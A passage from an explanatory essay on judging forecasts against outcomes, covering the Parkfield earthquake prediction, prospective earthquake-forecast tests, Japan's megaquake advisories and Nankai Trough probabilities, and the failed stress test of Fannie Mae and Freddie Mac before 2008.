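| Size | About magnitude 6 | Magnitude 6.0 | Yes |
| Direction | Northwest to southeast | Mainly southeast to northwest | No |
| Foreshock | Magnitude 5.1, 17 minutes before, in 1934 and 1966 | None, even of magnitude 0 | No |

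Some of these features are stronger evidence than others. The match in size is weak evidence that Parkfield has a characteristic earthquake. By the Gutenberg-Richter relation, earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each unit of magnitude, so about three quarters of all earthquakes of magnitude 5.7 or more are smaller than 6.3. Even if a theory implied that the earthquake was certain to fall in that range, the match would be only 1.3 times as likely under the theory as under the Gutenberg-Richter relation.

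The match in location is better evidence, although it was partly guaranteed because an earthquake at Parkfield prompted the comparison. The rupture began close to the section's southeastern end and could have continued into the locked part of the fault, a possibility Bakun and Lindh had taken seriously. But it stayed within the section, which Harris and Arrowsmith count as evidence that the fault has segments.

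The direction of the rupture was a stricter test than its size. Suppose the theory gave a 90 percent chance of a rupture towards the southeast, and a rival theory gave each direction 50 percent. The earthquake ruptured the other way, to which the theory gave only 10 percent, so the likelihood ratio is 0.2 and outweighs the match in size. In 1998, Andrew Michael and Lucile Jones had published a definition of the Parkfield earthquake that included its extent but not its direction. The actual earthquake met their definition, partly because the definition predicted less.

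The unexpected direction of the 2004 rupture also casts doubt on some of the original evidence. Seismograms recorded in the Netherlands had looked almost identical for the earthquakes of 1922, 1934 and 1966, which suggested that the ruptures were almost identical too. Harris and Arrowsmith report that the 2004 earthquake also looked similar on distant instruments, even though its rupture ran mainly in the opposite direction. Distant records can evidently look similar even when the ruptures differ in an important respect.

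The missing foreshock is harder to grade. Bakun and Lindh had noted that there were probably no magnitude 5 foreshocks in 1881, 1901 or 1922, so only two of the five earthquakes since 1881 fitted the pattern. Roeloffs and Langbein cite a foreshock rate of about 35 percent for earthquakes of magnitude 5 or larger in southern California. When no foreshock came at Parkfield, a forecaster who had given one a 40 percent probability would have done almost as well as that baseline. A forecaster who had taken 1934 and 1966 as the template and given it 90 percent would have done much worse, with a likelihood ratio of about 0.15 against the baseline. The public warning system depended heavily on foreshocks, so the earthquake came without the warning that the experiment was meant to provide.

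### Did the forecast fail twice?

In *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes*, Jackson and Kagan (2006) argue that the 2004 earthquake missed the prediction in character as well as in time, and that a simple null hypothesis would have led people to expect it anyway. They also say the prediction was too vague to meet the accepted definition of a prediction, so a chance earthquake had a reasonable probability of fitting the general description.

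The complaint about vagueness is partly justified. Bakun and Lindh described the expected earthquake in detail, but according to USGS they also allowed for it to grow to between magnitude 6.5 and 7. Other researchers published their own descriptions. Kagan, Jackson and Geller argue that almost any earthquake between magnitude 5.5 and 7.5 with a rupture longer than 20 kilometres would have matched at least one of the descriptions.

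Their evidence for the null hypothesis is weaker. They plotted the magnitudes of earthquakes recorded around Parkfield from 1967 to 2005 and found that the Gutenberg-Richter relation fitted them, including the 2004 earthquake. They say the characteristic model would have produced more magnitude 6 earthquakes than the relation predicts. But a fault that broke exactly every 22 years after 1966 would have broken in 1988 and then in 2010, so it too would have produced one magnitude 6 earthquake in that period. The plot therefore does little to distinguish the two theories.

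The null hypothesis has also varied. Kagan (1997), in *Statistical Aspects of Parkfield Earthquake Sequence and Parkfield Prediction Experiment*, derived a rate from the fault's deformation and put the probability of a magnitude 6 or larger earthquake starting in the Parkfield area below 1 percent a year. At that rate, the chance of one between the start of 1985 and September 2004 was less than 18 percent, so it is hard to call the 2004 earthquake expected. A rate based on the historical sequence makes it much less surprising, but Kagan considers that sequence a product of selection. Seismologists chose Parkfield because of its striking record, and among many faults, a few will have a regular-looking series of earthquakes by chance.

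USGS scientists and their partners judge the forecast more kindly. CISN accepts that the timing "clearly failed" but says the earthquake matched some other parts of the forecast, including place and size. NASA Earth Observatory goes too far in saying that the earthquake's "magnitude and behavior fulfilled the prediction", because the rupture direction didn't match and there was no foreshock. CISN and the critics mostly agree on the facts but disagree about how much credit the forecast deserves for the features that matched. The critics are right that it deserves little, because those features would have been fairly likely without the theory.

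### Instruments in place

The experiment's defenders have a stronger case when they point to the data it collected. The USGS and the state of California each put in a million dollars to start the experiment. By the early 1990s there were 21 networks designed to detect changes before the earthquake, and ten more to record the shaking and its effects. Bakun, Aagaard and colleagues (2005), in *Implications for prediction and hazard assessment from the 2004 Parkfield earthquake*, say the 2004 earthquake was the first large one to occur in the middle of a dense network built to record it. Harris and Arrowsmith say so many instruments were there because of the hope that the earthquake would be predictable.

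Before the 1966 earthquake, visitors noticed fresh cracks along the fault, and an irrigation pipe across it broke nine hours before the earthquake. If these were signs that the fault was already slipping quietly, a similar slip might give warning of the next earthquake. In 2004 the instruments at Parkfield recorded nothing statistically unusual before the earthquake. Because they could have detected a large quiet slip, this is evidence against one, but it is not evidence against a small slip. Roeloffs and Langbein had calculated that even Parkfield's sensitive strain meters would miss the amount of slip in a magnitude 4.7 earthquake if it were spread over two or three days.

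The network also showed that the fault kept slipping after the earthquake, by an amount comparable to the slip during the earthquake. The instruments could record this as long as they were near the rupture and still working when it came, even if the forecast was wrong about the date, the direction or the foreshock.

The instruments at Parkfield might have been more useful elsewhere, however. While scientists waited there, two magnitude 7 earthquakes struck California near large population centres that had fewer instruments. Roeloffs and Langbein reply that, even after the forecast failed, nobody knew of a place where a magnitude 6 earthquake was more likely soon. To choose a site, scientists only had to rank places by how likely an earthquake was, so Parkfield could be a sensible choice even though the forecast date was wrong.

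### Wider windows

Bakun and Lindh's model was easy to refute because it didn't allow late earthquakes. Its successors describe the intervals with a probability curve, whose width is an additional number that researchers have to estimate. Roeloffs and Langbein compare three such curves. One uses intervals pooled from many faults, another uses Parkfield's own five, and the last adds smaller earthquakes that a search of historical records placed on the fault in 1877 and 1908. The curves imply these ranges for the earthquake after 1966:

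| Basis for the forecast | 95 percent range | Includes 2004? |
|---|---|---|
| Bakun and Lindh's line, without 1934 | 1983 to 1993 | No |
| Intervals pooled from many faults | 1980 to 1998 | No |
| Parkfield's own five intervals | 1977 to 2008 | Yes |
| Parkfield's intervals, with 1877 and 1908 added | 1970 to 2017 | Yes |

All three curves date from before 2004, so nobody widened them to fit the earthquake. They also better reflect how little five intervals can show. But a forecaster using the third row couldn't have been clearly wrong until 2008. The earthquake also did little to support that curve, because from October 1993 onwards it gave the actual date about the same probability as a constant rate of one earthquake every 21.9 years.

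With the 2004 earthquake included in the record, CISN said the earthquake "was not late according to current models". The irregularity of a series of earthquakes is roughly the standard deviation of the intervals between them divided by their mean. By the method of California's official forecasts, it was 0.44 for the seven Parkfield earthquakes, well within the usual range of 0.3 to 0.7. But that figure describes past earthquakes, including the late one.

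Jackson and Kagan object that the versions used in official hazard calculations have become harder to refute in other ways, because they allow for uncertain parameters and for segments that affect one another. A late earthquake can then be attributed to a neighbouring fault, and one that runs past the end of its segment can be explained as two segments breaking together. Faults probably do behave in both ways, but unless the modeller states the probability of each beforehand, almost any earthquake will fit the model. *Is there a basis for preferring characteristic earthquakes over a Gutenberg–Richter distribution* (2009) likewise warns that models built from segments can become complex and contain much unquantified uncertainty.

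Kagan argued in 1997 that the Parkfield experiment could give no statistically significant result for many decades. At the average rate since 1857, ten more intervals between Parkfield earthquakes would take until about 2250. Page, Milner and Field pool many faults instead. In *Testing Characteristic Magnitude Distributions in Modern PSHA Models*, they use the 2023 national hazard model for the United States to test whether faults have more large earthquakes than their small earthquakes would suggest.

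## Short-term earthquake forecasts and Japan's megaquake advisories

Disputes over the gap maps and the Parkfield forecast were repeatedly about which earthquakes counted, how large they had to be, and whose catalogue to use. The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability, an international network of research groups, settles these matters before a test begins. Its organisers fix the region, period, magnitude range, catalogue and scoring method. Forecasters then submit their numbers or, if the forecast changes from day to day, the program that produces it. After that, nobody can change the forecasts or the rules, and software computes the scores.

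The tests are strict, but most of the earthquakes in them are too small to do much damage. Japan's government uses similar statistics to warn of earthquakes of magnitude 8 and above, which are too rare for such tests.

### Forecasts fixed in advance

The approach started with a five-year test in California, from 2006 to 2010. Sachs, Lee and colleagues (2012), in *Implications of the Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models test of earthquake forecasts*, call it the first competitive comparison of prospective earthquake forecasts. The organisers divided the region into 7,682 cells, each a tenth of a degree (about 10 kilometres) across. For every cell, each forecaster gave the expected number of earthquakes in each 0.1-magnitude step from 4.95 upwards. Thirty-one earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or above occurred in the region during the test.

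Sachs and colleagues judged how well the forecasts located earthquakes separately from how well they predicted the total number, which the number test checks. They rescaled each of the eleven forecasts so that, for a given magnitude, the shares of all the cells added up to one. The 31 earthquakes fell in 27 combinations of cell and magnitude. For these combinations, Sachs and colleagues counted how often each forecast had given the largest share of the eleven, and averaged each forecast's shares.

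Neither measure is strictly proper. A forecaster would get the highest expected average by putting the whole forecast on the single most likely cell, even though no seismologist believes such a forecast. Sachs and colleagues draw the modest conclusion that the test illustrated the choices a forecaster has to make about where to place the probability.

Later tests mostly use information gain, which avoids this problem. For each earthquake, the rate that one forecast gave for that place and magnitude is divided by the rate that a rival gave, and the natural logarithm of the result is taken. The gain per earthquake is the average of these logarithms, corrected for any difference in the total number of earthquakes the two forecasts expected. A gain of 1 means that each earthquake, on average, multiplies the odds in the first forecast's favour by about 2.7.

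Bayona, Savran and colleagues used it in *Are Regionally Calibrated Seismicity Models More Informative than Global Models?* (2023) to test forecasts for California, New Zealand and Italy against earthquakes from 2014 through 2021. The best California forecast was HKJ, named after Agnès Helmstetter and two of the gap hypothesis's critics, Yan Kagan and David Jackson. This simple model smooths the locations of earthquakes of magnitude 2 and above from 1981 to 2005 into a map, on the assumption that larger earthquakes will follow the same pattern. Its gain over the second-best forecast, a global model called GEAR1, was about 1.0 per earthquake.

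California had 38 target earthquakes in those eight years. Treating them as independent gives a likelihood ratio of more than 10^16 to one in favour of HKJ. But they included the 2019 Ridgecrest sequence, in which a magnitude 7.1 earthquake and related earthquakes struck the same small area, so they weren't independent. A forecast that happened to give that area a high rate got credit for it repeatedly.

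The same problem affects the tests in Italy. In 2010, researchers there agreed on data sources, rules and formats for a ten-year experiment. Iturrieta, Bayona and colleagues report in *Evaluation of a Decade-Long Prospective Earthquake Forecasting Experiment in Italy* that the best models used more than a century of earthquake records and information about faults. The models' rankings were stable over time, which they take as a sign that ten years can be enough to separate good forecasts from poor ones in Italy. No model adequately described how the earthquakes clustered in space.

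Tests over shorter periods gave less stable results. For 2014 through 2021, Bayona, Savran and colleagues had only 11 target earthquakes in Italy, and their two best models differed from the three that performed best in an earlier test of 2009 to 2014. They attribute the difference mainly to a single sequence in the Emilia region in 2012, which also had 11 target earthquakes. A ten-year test is better than a five-year one, but a decade with two or three important sequences is still a small sample, however many earthquakes it contains.

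Next-day forecasts can be tested much more often. *A benchmark database of ten years of prospective next-day earthquake forecasts* (Serafini, Bayona and colleagues, 2025) describes 25 automated models from nine research groups. The models produced more than 50,000 daily forecasts of earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 and above in California between August 2007 and August 2018. Many of the models are based on the idea that every earthquake temporarily raises the rate of others nearby, and that each of those does the same. The standard version is the epidemic-type aftershock sequence (ETAS) model.

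The title of a follow-up analysis of these forecasts by Bayona, Serafini and colleagues states its main finding: *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with decadal prospective observations in California*. According to the supplement, the comparisons between models use 560 earthquakes over six periods at magnitude 3.95 and above, but only 7 earthquakes in one period and 6 in another at magnitude 4.95 and above. Some of the daily forecasts are also permanently missing because of computer system failures, especially after 2016.

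The figure of fifty thousand forecasts therefore overstates how much testing took place. On a quiet day, every model correctly gives a very low probability of an earthquake. The models differ mainly on the few days around a large earthquake, and there were hardly any such days for earthquakes one magnitude unit larger.

### From magnitude 5 to magnitude 8

An earthquake of magnitude 8 releases about 30,000 times as much energy as one of magnitude 5. Tests on magnitude 5 earthquakes are substitute evidence about it, and their value depends on how well the one kind of earthquake stands in for the other. For numbers, seismologists rely on the Gutenberg-Richter relation:

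log₁₀ N = a − bM

Here N is the number of earthquakes per year of magnitude M or more, a reflects how active the region is, and b measures how quickly earthquakes become rarer as they get larger. If b is 1, as is usually assumed, earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more are a thousand times rarer than those of magnitude 5 or more.

A small error in b greatly changes the estimated rate of earthquakes three units of magnitude larger. California's 38 earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or more in eight years come to 4.75 a year. With b equal to 1, that implies an earthquake of magnitude 7.95 or more about every 210 years. With 0.9 the interval is about 105 years, and with 1.1 it is about 420. The value of b can differ between regions by more than this. Alim (2026), in *Evaluating Neural Probabilistic Forecasts of Sparse Earthquake Counts*, estimated a b of 1.42 for the mountains of Central Asia, which would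 make earthquakes three units larger 18,000 times rarer.

The relation must also predict too many earthquakes above some magnitude, since a fault can't break along more than its whole length. That magnitude is hard to estimate because the largest earthquakes are missing from a short record. Supporters of the characteristic earthquake hypothesis expect the relation to predict too few large earthquakes on some faults. A test that stops at magnitude 5 can't detect either error.

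Using small earthquakes to forecast large ones also assumes that both strike in the same areas. HKJ's success supports this assumption for forecasting magnitude 5 earthquakes from magnitude 2 ones. Bayona, Savran and colleagues see some support in Italy too, where one of the best two models used small earthquakes. But the results from New Zealand are a reason for caution. GEAR1 beat the national hazard model there by about 0.5 per earthquake over 47 target earthquakes, including the magnitude 7.8 Kaikōura earthquake of 2016. Bayona, Savran and colleagues compared the models cell by cell and found that the national model did better for Kaikōura and some of the aftershocks around it, because it contained information about faults there. GEAR1 scored higher overall because it did better for earthquakes of about magnitude 5 some 170 kilometres away.

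So the forecast that scored best in the test had done worse on the one earthquake that mattered most. This single case shows that the ranking can depend on an earthquake's size, though not that fault maps are generally better for large earthquakes. Something similar may have happened in California, where a model based on faults scored badly because it forecast far more earthquakes than occurred. Bayona, Savran and colleagues suggest that the faults are in a quiet period. They may be right, but they offered this explanation afterwards, and confirming it will take more than eight years of moderate earthquakes.

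Alim's study shows that a forecast can be adequate on average but badly wrong about extremes. It divides the Tian Shan and Pamir mountains into large cells and counts earthquakes of magnitude 4.5 or more in each cell every week. Of the 2,448 combinations of cell and week in the test period, six had three or more earthquakes. A version of ETAS that treated the weekly counts as Poisson predicted 0.72 such combinations. Adding one parameter, which let the counts vary more widely, raised the prediction to 4.45, close enough to six that chance could explain the difference. A blind test on data from 2024 to September 2026 again rejected the Poisson forecasts.

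Adding smaller earthquakes also made the forecast's error look much smaller, because the catalogue misses many of them. When Alim lowered the threshold to magnitude 3, the shortfall shrank from a factor of 8.3 to 2.8.

### One chance in a hundred

In March 2011, a magnitude 7.3 earthquake struck off northeastern Japan two days before the magnitude 9.0 Tohoku earthquake. In 1963, a magnitude 7.0 earthquake near the island of Etorofu preceded one of magnitude 8.5 by 18 hours. With such cases in mind, the Japanese government introduced the Off the Coast of Hokkaido and Sanriku Subsequent Earthquake Advisory in December 2022. Sanriku is the Pacific coast of northeastern Honshu.

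The Japan Meteorological Agency issues a week-long advisory after an earthquake with a moment magnitude of 7.0 or more in the area where the government expects a megaquake, or close enough to affect that area. Moment magnitude comes from a detailed analysis of the fault's slip and can differ from the magnitude in the first news reports. The government asks people along the coast to check their supplies, sleep in clothes they can flee in and keep an emergency bag at hand, but otherwise to carry on as usual.

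When an advisory is issued, the chance of an earthquake of roughly magnitude 8 or more within that week is claimed to be about 1 percent. Japan's Cabinet Office (2022) published this figure before the system began, so the advisories are a prospective test of it.

The Cabinet Office's guidelines for the advisory base the probability of a second large earthquake on worldwide records from 1904 to 2017. Of the 1,477 earthquakes of moment magnitude 7.0 or more in that period, 17 (1.15 percent) were followed within seven days and 500 kilometres by an earthquake of 7.8 or more. After a first earthquake of magnitude 8.0 or more, the chance is about one in ten.

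In a later explanatory sheet, the Cabinet Office extends the count to 2021 and finds 19 cases out of 1,529, or 1.24 percent. Sixteen of the 19 came within the first three days. The sheet compares the counts with values from an ETAS model, so the theory that the Collaboratory tests on small earthquakes also describes how the danger of a megaquake fades.

The count is a backtest, and it includes the Tohoku earthquake that prompted the system. Leaving Tohoku out gives 16 cases in 1,476, which is still 1.1 percent. A more serious problem is that the worldwide average may not apply to this coast. By the guidelines' count, 49 earthquakes there between 1904 and 2017 would have met the conditions for an advisory. If both known precedents are among them, the local rate is 4 percent, but two cases are too few to show that northern Japan differs from the rest of the world.

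The official probability for an ordinary week is about 0.1 percent. The Cabinet Office derived this from the most dangerous stretch of the coast, off Nemuro in Hokkaido, where a government committee puts the chance of an earthquake of around magnitude 8 within 30 years at about 90 percent. If the probability is the same in each of the 1,565 weeks, that is 0.15 percent a week. An earlier estimate of 80 percent gives 0.10 percent. The comparison is rough, because the 0.1 percent applies to one stretch of coast and the 1 percent applies to anywhere within 500 kilometres of an earthquake. The 0.1 percent still provides a useful null hypothesis, that a magnitude 7 earthquake does not change the danger.

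### The advisories so far

By the end of August 2026, the agency had issued two advisories for northern Japan. The table also includes a June 2026 earthquake that did not lead to an advisory, and an advisory for the Nankai Trough, off the country's southern coast, which is covered by a separate system.

| Earthquake | Reported magnitude | Advisory | What followed within a week |
|---|---|---|---|
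| 8 August 2024, off Kyushu | 7.1 | Nankai Trough, to 15 August | No megaquake |
| 8 December 2025, off Aomori | 7.5 | Northern Japan, to 16 December | No megaquake |
| 20 April 2026, off Sanriku | 7.7 | Northern Japan, to 27 April | No megaquake |
| 25 June 2026, off Iwate | 7.2 | None | No megaquake |

The December earthquake had a moment magnitude of 7.4, according to the Cabinet Office and the Meteorological Agency (2025). They announced the advisory at two in the morning, less than three hours after the shock. The largest aftershock by the following afternoon had a magnitude of 6.4, according to the government's Earthquake Research Committee (2025) in *Evaluation of Earthquake Offshore East of Aomori Prefecture on December 8, 2025*. The April earthquake also had a moment magnitude of 7.4, according to the two agencies' April 2026 announcement. On the last day of the April advisory, a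 magnitude 6.2 earthquake struck Hokkaido. *Quake Advisory Lifted 1 Week after Major Temblor off Northeastern Japan* (Jiji Press, 2026) reports that the Meteorological Agency didn't think it was directly linked to the earlier April earthquake.

The June earthquake shook parts of Aomori as hard as the December one had. But its moment magnitude was only 6.8, so the Meteorological Agency (2026) announced within three hours that it fell below the threshold. If a megaquake had come the next day, the warning system would have looked like it had failed terribly, but the case wouldn't have counted for or against the 1 percent claim. The rule was set beforehand, so nobody could decide afterwards whether to include the case.

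A megaquake with no magnitude 7 earthquake before it wouldn't refute the claim either, because the claim is about how often a magnitude 7 earthquake leads to a megaquake. A coast could have many megaquakes without warning even if the 1 percent figure is right. The two agencies warn that earthquakes of magnitude 8 and above often strike when no advisory is in force.

### How many quiet weeks it would take

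The trigger has now occurred twice in northern Japan, but the claim is still almost untested. A quiet week has a probability of 99 percent if the official figure is right and 99.9 percent if the first earthquake makes no difference, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.991. Two quiet advisories bring the ratio to 0.982, so someone who thought the two figures equally likely before December 2025 should now give the official one a probability of 49.5 percent. Adding the Nankai advisory would lower that to 49.3 percent. However, it isn't clear that the Nankai case belongs in the count, because a leaflet from the city of Ishinomaki gives the same one in a hundred for both systems but derives it only for the northern one.

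For the quiet weeks to favour the 0.1 percent figure by 20 to 1, there would have to be n of them, where

(0.99 / 0.999)^n = 1/20

The answer is about 330 advisories in a row without a megaquake. The guidelines expect an advisory every 2.3 years on average, so this would take about 760 years. Such a run would have a probability of less than 4 percent if the 1 percent figure were right, and about 72 percent if the 0.1 percent figure were right.

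A single megaquake during an advisory would shift the odds far more than a quiet advisory does. It is ten times as probable under the official figure, so it would favour that figure 10 to 1, and about 250 quiet advisories would be needed to cancel it out. If it came during the next advisory, it would persuade many people, with good reason, that the system works. But one event would reveal little about the exact rate, since it would favour a true rate of 2 percent over 1 percent by only 2 to 1.

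These calculations treat each advisory as a separate trial, which overstates the evidence because the earthquakes are clustered. No earthquake met the conditions for an advisory between March 2012 and December 2025, and then two did within five months. The Meteorological Agency's report on the June earthquake (2026) places the April and June earthquakes in a single zone that has been active since November 2025, with the December earthquake just to the north. If something about this stretch of the plate boundary currently makes a megaquake more or less likely, it affects all of these weeks.

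The world has about 13 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more a year, so pooling them gives 330 trials in about 25 years, compared with 760 years in northern Japan alone. The two official counts also provide a small test. Extending the record from 2017 to 2021 added 52 earthquakes and two cases in which a larger one followed, which favours a 1 percent chance of a larger earthquake over a 0.1 percent chance by about 64 to 1. The government also switched to a newer version of the catalogue, so revisions to older earthquakes may account for part of the difference. Still, if northern Japan behaves like other places where large earthquakes occur, the worldwide record supports the 1 percent figure far more strongly than the advisories can count against it.

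Coastal residents may react more strongly to the quiet weeks than the probabilities justify. The city of Rikuzentakata surveyed 1,000 residents in June 2026, and just under half replied. According to the newspaper Tohkai Shimpo (2026), 90 percent thought the advisories necessary, but 31 percent did nothing special during the April advisory. The head of the city's disaster office expects people to get used to uneventful advisories, and he is watching whether they make a habit of checking their supplies or of ignoring the warning.

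The government's guidelines anticipate this by asking people to think of a quiet week as a practice swing in baseball rather than a swing and a miss. The comparison could be an excuse if the forecast had been for 50 percent, but a forecast of 1 percent means that 99 in 100 such weeks should be quiet. Even a small, poorly tested probability can justify precautions such as keeping a bag by the bed, because they take little effort compared with the harm they might prevent. In the worst case the government considered, an earthquake and tsunami along the Japan Trench on a winter night would kill about 199,000 people, and better preparation, including faster evacuation, could reduce that by about 80 percent.

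### Two probabilities for the Nankai Trough

The Nankai Trough runs from Suruga Bay, southwest of Tokyo, to the sea off Kyushu. At least nine earthquakes of about magnitude 8 or 9 have struck along it since 684, most recently in the 1940s. At the start of 2025, the Earthquake Research Committee put the chance of another within 30 years at about 80 percent. In September it replaced that figure with two ranges, "approximately 60-90% or higher" and "20-50%". *Nankai Trough megaquake* (Japan Science and Technology Agency, JST, 2025) says this was the first time the committee had listed two probabilities for one earthquake.

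The higher figure comes from a version of the time-predictable model, which Bakun and Lindh had considered for Parkfield. The committee measured how far the fault slipped in the earthquakes of 1707, 1854 and 1946 using records of how much each one raised the harbour at Murotsu, on the island of Shikoku. The harbour rose less in 1946 than in 1707, so the model gives a shorter wait after 1946 than the 147 years that followed the 1707 earthquake.

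The lower figure comes from the Brownian passage time model, which the committee uses for other faults in Japan. It resembles Bakun and Lindh's model of stress building to a limit, but adds random fluctuations in the stress, so an earthquake can come late as well as early. The dates of past earthquakes determine the average interval and how much the intervals vary. The model then gives the chance of an earthquake within the next 30 years, given that about 80 have passed since the last one. It does not use the harbour data, so the size of the last slip does not affect the forecast.

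The committee had used a time-predictable model since 2013. Critics objected that it ignored errors in the old measurements of uplift, and that using a special model for one fault might have inflated the probability. In response, the committee combined the two approaches for the higher figure. The revised model keeps the random variation, makes the expected wait depend on the last slip, and allows for errors in the uplift data. It is based on research by Ogata in 2002 and by Nomura and colleagues in 2011, according to *New developments in space-time earthquake forecasting and monitoring* (2025) by the STAR-E Project, a Japanese programme on earthquake data.

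Allowing for measurement errors widened the range, but there are still only three uplifts. They give two completed intervals, of 147 and 92 years, to test whether a larger slip leads to a longer wait. The model failed at Parkfield, which had five intervals. The Nankai Trough is a different kind of fault and the model may suit it better, but two intervals could easily fit by luck.

The simpler model uses more earthquakes, though historians may have missed some of the early ones. Its forecast is also a weaker claim. The nine earthquakes from 684 to 1946 were on average 158 years apart, and a Poisson process with that average gives a 17 percent chance of at least one in any 30 years. The bottom of the lower range is therefore close to the forecast someone would make without knowing when the last earthquake happened.

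The committee said it could not determine which model was scientifically better, so it published both. JST reports confusion among officials in the areas that have to prepare. It also warns against merging the figures into a single range of 20 to 90 percent, because they come from separate calculations. People may also choose whichever figure suits them. For example, a town that has put off building an evacuation tower could cite the official 20 percent figure to justify the delay.

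Those worries about communication are reasonable, but publishing a single figure caused worse problems. It hid a disagreement that could change the estimate by a factor of two or more. It also made the Nankai Trough look more dangerous than other faults partly because the committee had used a different model for it. With both figures published, readers can at least compare the trough with other faults using the same model.

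The committee's advice to emphasise the higher range, on the principle of acting when in doubt, is harder to defend as science. The principle is sensible for deciding whether to build a sea wall, because too little preparation could do far more harm than too much, but it gives no reason to think the higher range is more likely to be right. Someone with no view on which model is better could take the middle of each range, 75 and 35 percent, and average them to get 55 percent. Unlike merging the ranges, this makes the weight given to each model explicit, and the weights can change as evidence comes in.

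JST plays down the choice by saying that both figures fall in the highest of the committee's three ranks of danger. That rank starts at 26 percent, so the lower end of the second range is below it. Still, few of the government's plans depend on the exact number. In July 2025, before the revision, it set a goal of reducing the worst-case death toll of 298,000 by 80 percent within ten years, which makes sense whether the probability is 35 percent or 75 percent.

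The next 30 years won't settle which model is right. Again taking the middle of each range, the earthquake happening in that time would favour the higher figure by about 2 to 1, and its not happening would favour the lower one by about 2.6 to 1.

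## Stress tests before the financial crisis of 2008

Seismologists can check a forecasting method on small earthquakes, which happen often. House prices rarely crash across a whole country, and small dips reveal little about what a crash would do, so bank supervisors use stress tests to estimate its effects. They choose a bad scenario, such as an 11 percent fall in house prices, and use equations to estimate how much a bank or mortgage company would lose. They then compare the loss with the company's capital, which is roughly the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything.

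### Scenario and equation

A stress test is a conditional theory of the form "if house prices follow this path, this company will lose this much", with the scenario as its trigger. The supervisor doesn't claim that the scenario will happen, or that nothing worse will. People tend to read a pass as a sign that the company is safe, but that follows only if the equations are right, the real crash isn't much worse than the scenario, and the company hasn't taken on much riskier business in the meantime.

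When a company passes its test but later fails, the scenario and the equations should be judged separately. Suppose a lender has $100 billion in mortgages and $1 billion in capital, and the scenario is a 10 percent fall in house prices. According to the equations, 2 percent of the loans would default and the lender would lose 30 percent of the money on each, or $0.6 billion in total, so it passes. Prices then fall by 20 percent and the lender loses $2.4 billion. Putting the 20 percent fall into the old equations would show what went wrong. If they give a loss of about $2.4 billion, the equations were fine and the scenario was too mild. If they give $0.9 billion, the equations were also wrong, because the lender would have passed even with the right scenario.

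### The test of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy American mortgages from lenders or guarantee them. By mid-2008 they held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of mortgage debt. A 1992 law created the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO) to regulate them and directed it to base a capital requirement on a stress test. *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) describes how the test worked and why it failed.

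The law required the companies to have enough capital to survive ten years of bad conditions, plus another 30 percent of that amount for management and operations risk. To define these conditions, OFHEO had to find the worst losses on mortgages in any group of neighbouring states with at least 5 percent of the country's population. It chose loans made in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma in 1983 and 1984. For the scenario, it took the path of house prices in that part of the country from 1984 to 1993 and applied it to the whole United States.

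The equations came from a sample of mortgages made between 1979 and 1997. They gave a loan's chance of defaulting in each quarter, based on factors such as its age, its size relative to the value of the house, and the probability that the borrower owed more than the house was worth. A second set gave the chance that the borrower would pay the loan off early. Every quarter, OFHEO ran the companies' current mortgages through the equations for ten simulated years, once with rising interest rates and once with falling ones, and added up the losses.

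The test took almost a decade to develop and came into force in the third quarter of 2002. Many people considered it state of the art. That year Joseph Stiglitz, Jonathan Orszag and Peter Orszag concluded in the series *Fannie Mae Papers* that if the companies met the standard, their risk of insolvency was "effectively zero". Both companies reported more capital than the test required in all 24 quarters it was in force. On 6 September 2008 the government declared them insolvent and took control of them, and they eventually needed $187.5 billion from the Treasury.

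### Old equations and a mild scenario

Frame and colleagues tested the equations using the house prices and interest rates that actually occurred, much like putting the 20 percent fall into the lender's equations above. The scenario therefore could not explain any remaining error. They looked at 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which made up about three quarters of the companies' business. About 2.0 percent of the loans on the books at the end of 2007 defaulted within two years, and the figure rose to 2.5 percent for 2008. The equations predicted about 0.5 percent for both years, so actual defaults were four to five times the prediction.

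OFHEO had never re-estimated the equations. When Frame and colleagues did so every quarter, using only the latest seven years of loan data, the errors after 2006 fell by about half. One reason was that small down payments had become more strongly associated with default. In data from before 2000, a loan for more than 90 percent of a house's value was about four times as likely to default as one for less than 60 percent. In data from 2001 to 2008, it was 16 times as likely.

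They then added information that the original equations lacked, including credit scores, whether borrowers had documented their income, local unemployment, and house prices by county instead of by region. The new equations predicted the steep rise in defaults but overestimated its size. Local unemployment and county house prices improved the forecasts most, while credit scores and income documentation made little difference.

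The scenario was also too mild. It had prices falling by 11 percent from peak to trough, compared with almost 18 percent in the real crash. Worse, it had prices rising by 2 percent over the first ten quarters, although loans are most likely to default in their first few years. To see how much this mattered, Frame and colleagues ran the full ten-year test with both price paths. The table shows when the estimated losses would first have exceeded the legal minimum capital for guarantees, 0.45 percent of the loans:

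| Equations | OFHEO's price scenario | Actual prices after 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Third quarter of 2008 | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
| Re-estimated every quarter | Fourth quarter of 2007 | Almost a year earlier |
| Re-estimated, with added information | Second quarter of 2007 | Third quarter of 2006 |

The original test would have given its warning in the same quarter that the government took over the companies. Better equations alone would have produced the warning five quarters earlier, with three of those quarters coming from re-estimation and two from the added information. Using the actual price path alone would have produced it three quarters earlier, and making both changes would have produced it two years before the takeover. By this measure, the equations caused more of the delay than the mild scenario did, and failing to re-estimate them caused as much delay as the scenario.

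This comparison is a backtest, and hindsight helps some of the changes more than others. Nobody in 2006 knew how far prices would fall, and the researchers chose the added information after the crash, when it was easier to guess what would matter. Re-estimation didn't need hindsight, because OFHEO could have adopted the rule "use the latest seven years of data" in 2002 without knowing anything about 2008. Frame and colleagues are also lenient about OFHEO's failure to anticipate the size of the price fall, because the national decline was the largest since records began, and a scenario so extreme that the companies could never fail might cost more than it was worth. They do criticise the assumption that prices would rise at first, which seems fair.

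There was also some evidence against the equations before the crash. They predicted too few defaults throughout 2002 to 2006, a bias the re-estimated version did not have. The errors were small, so they could hardly have shown how badly the equations would do in a crash. But they were all in the same direction, and comparing each quarter's forecast with the defaults that followed would have been enough to find them.

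### Loans that didn't exist yet

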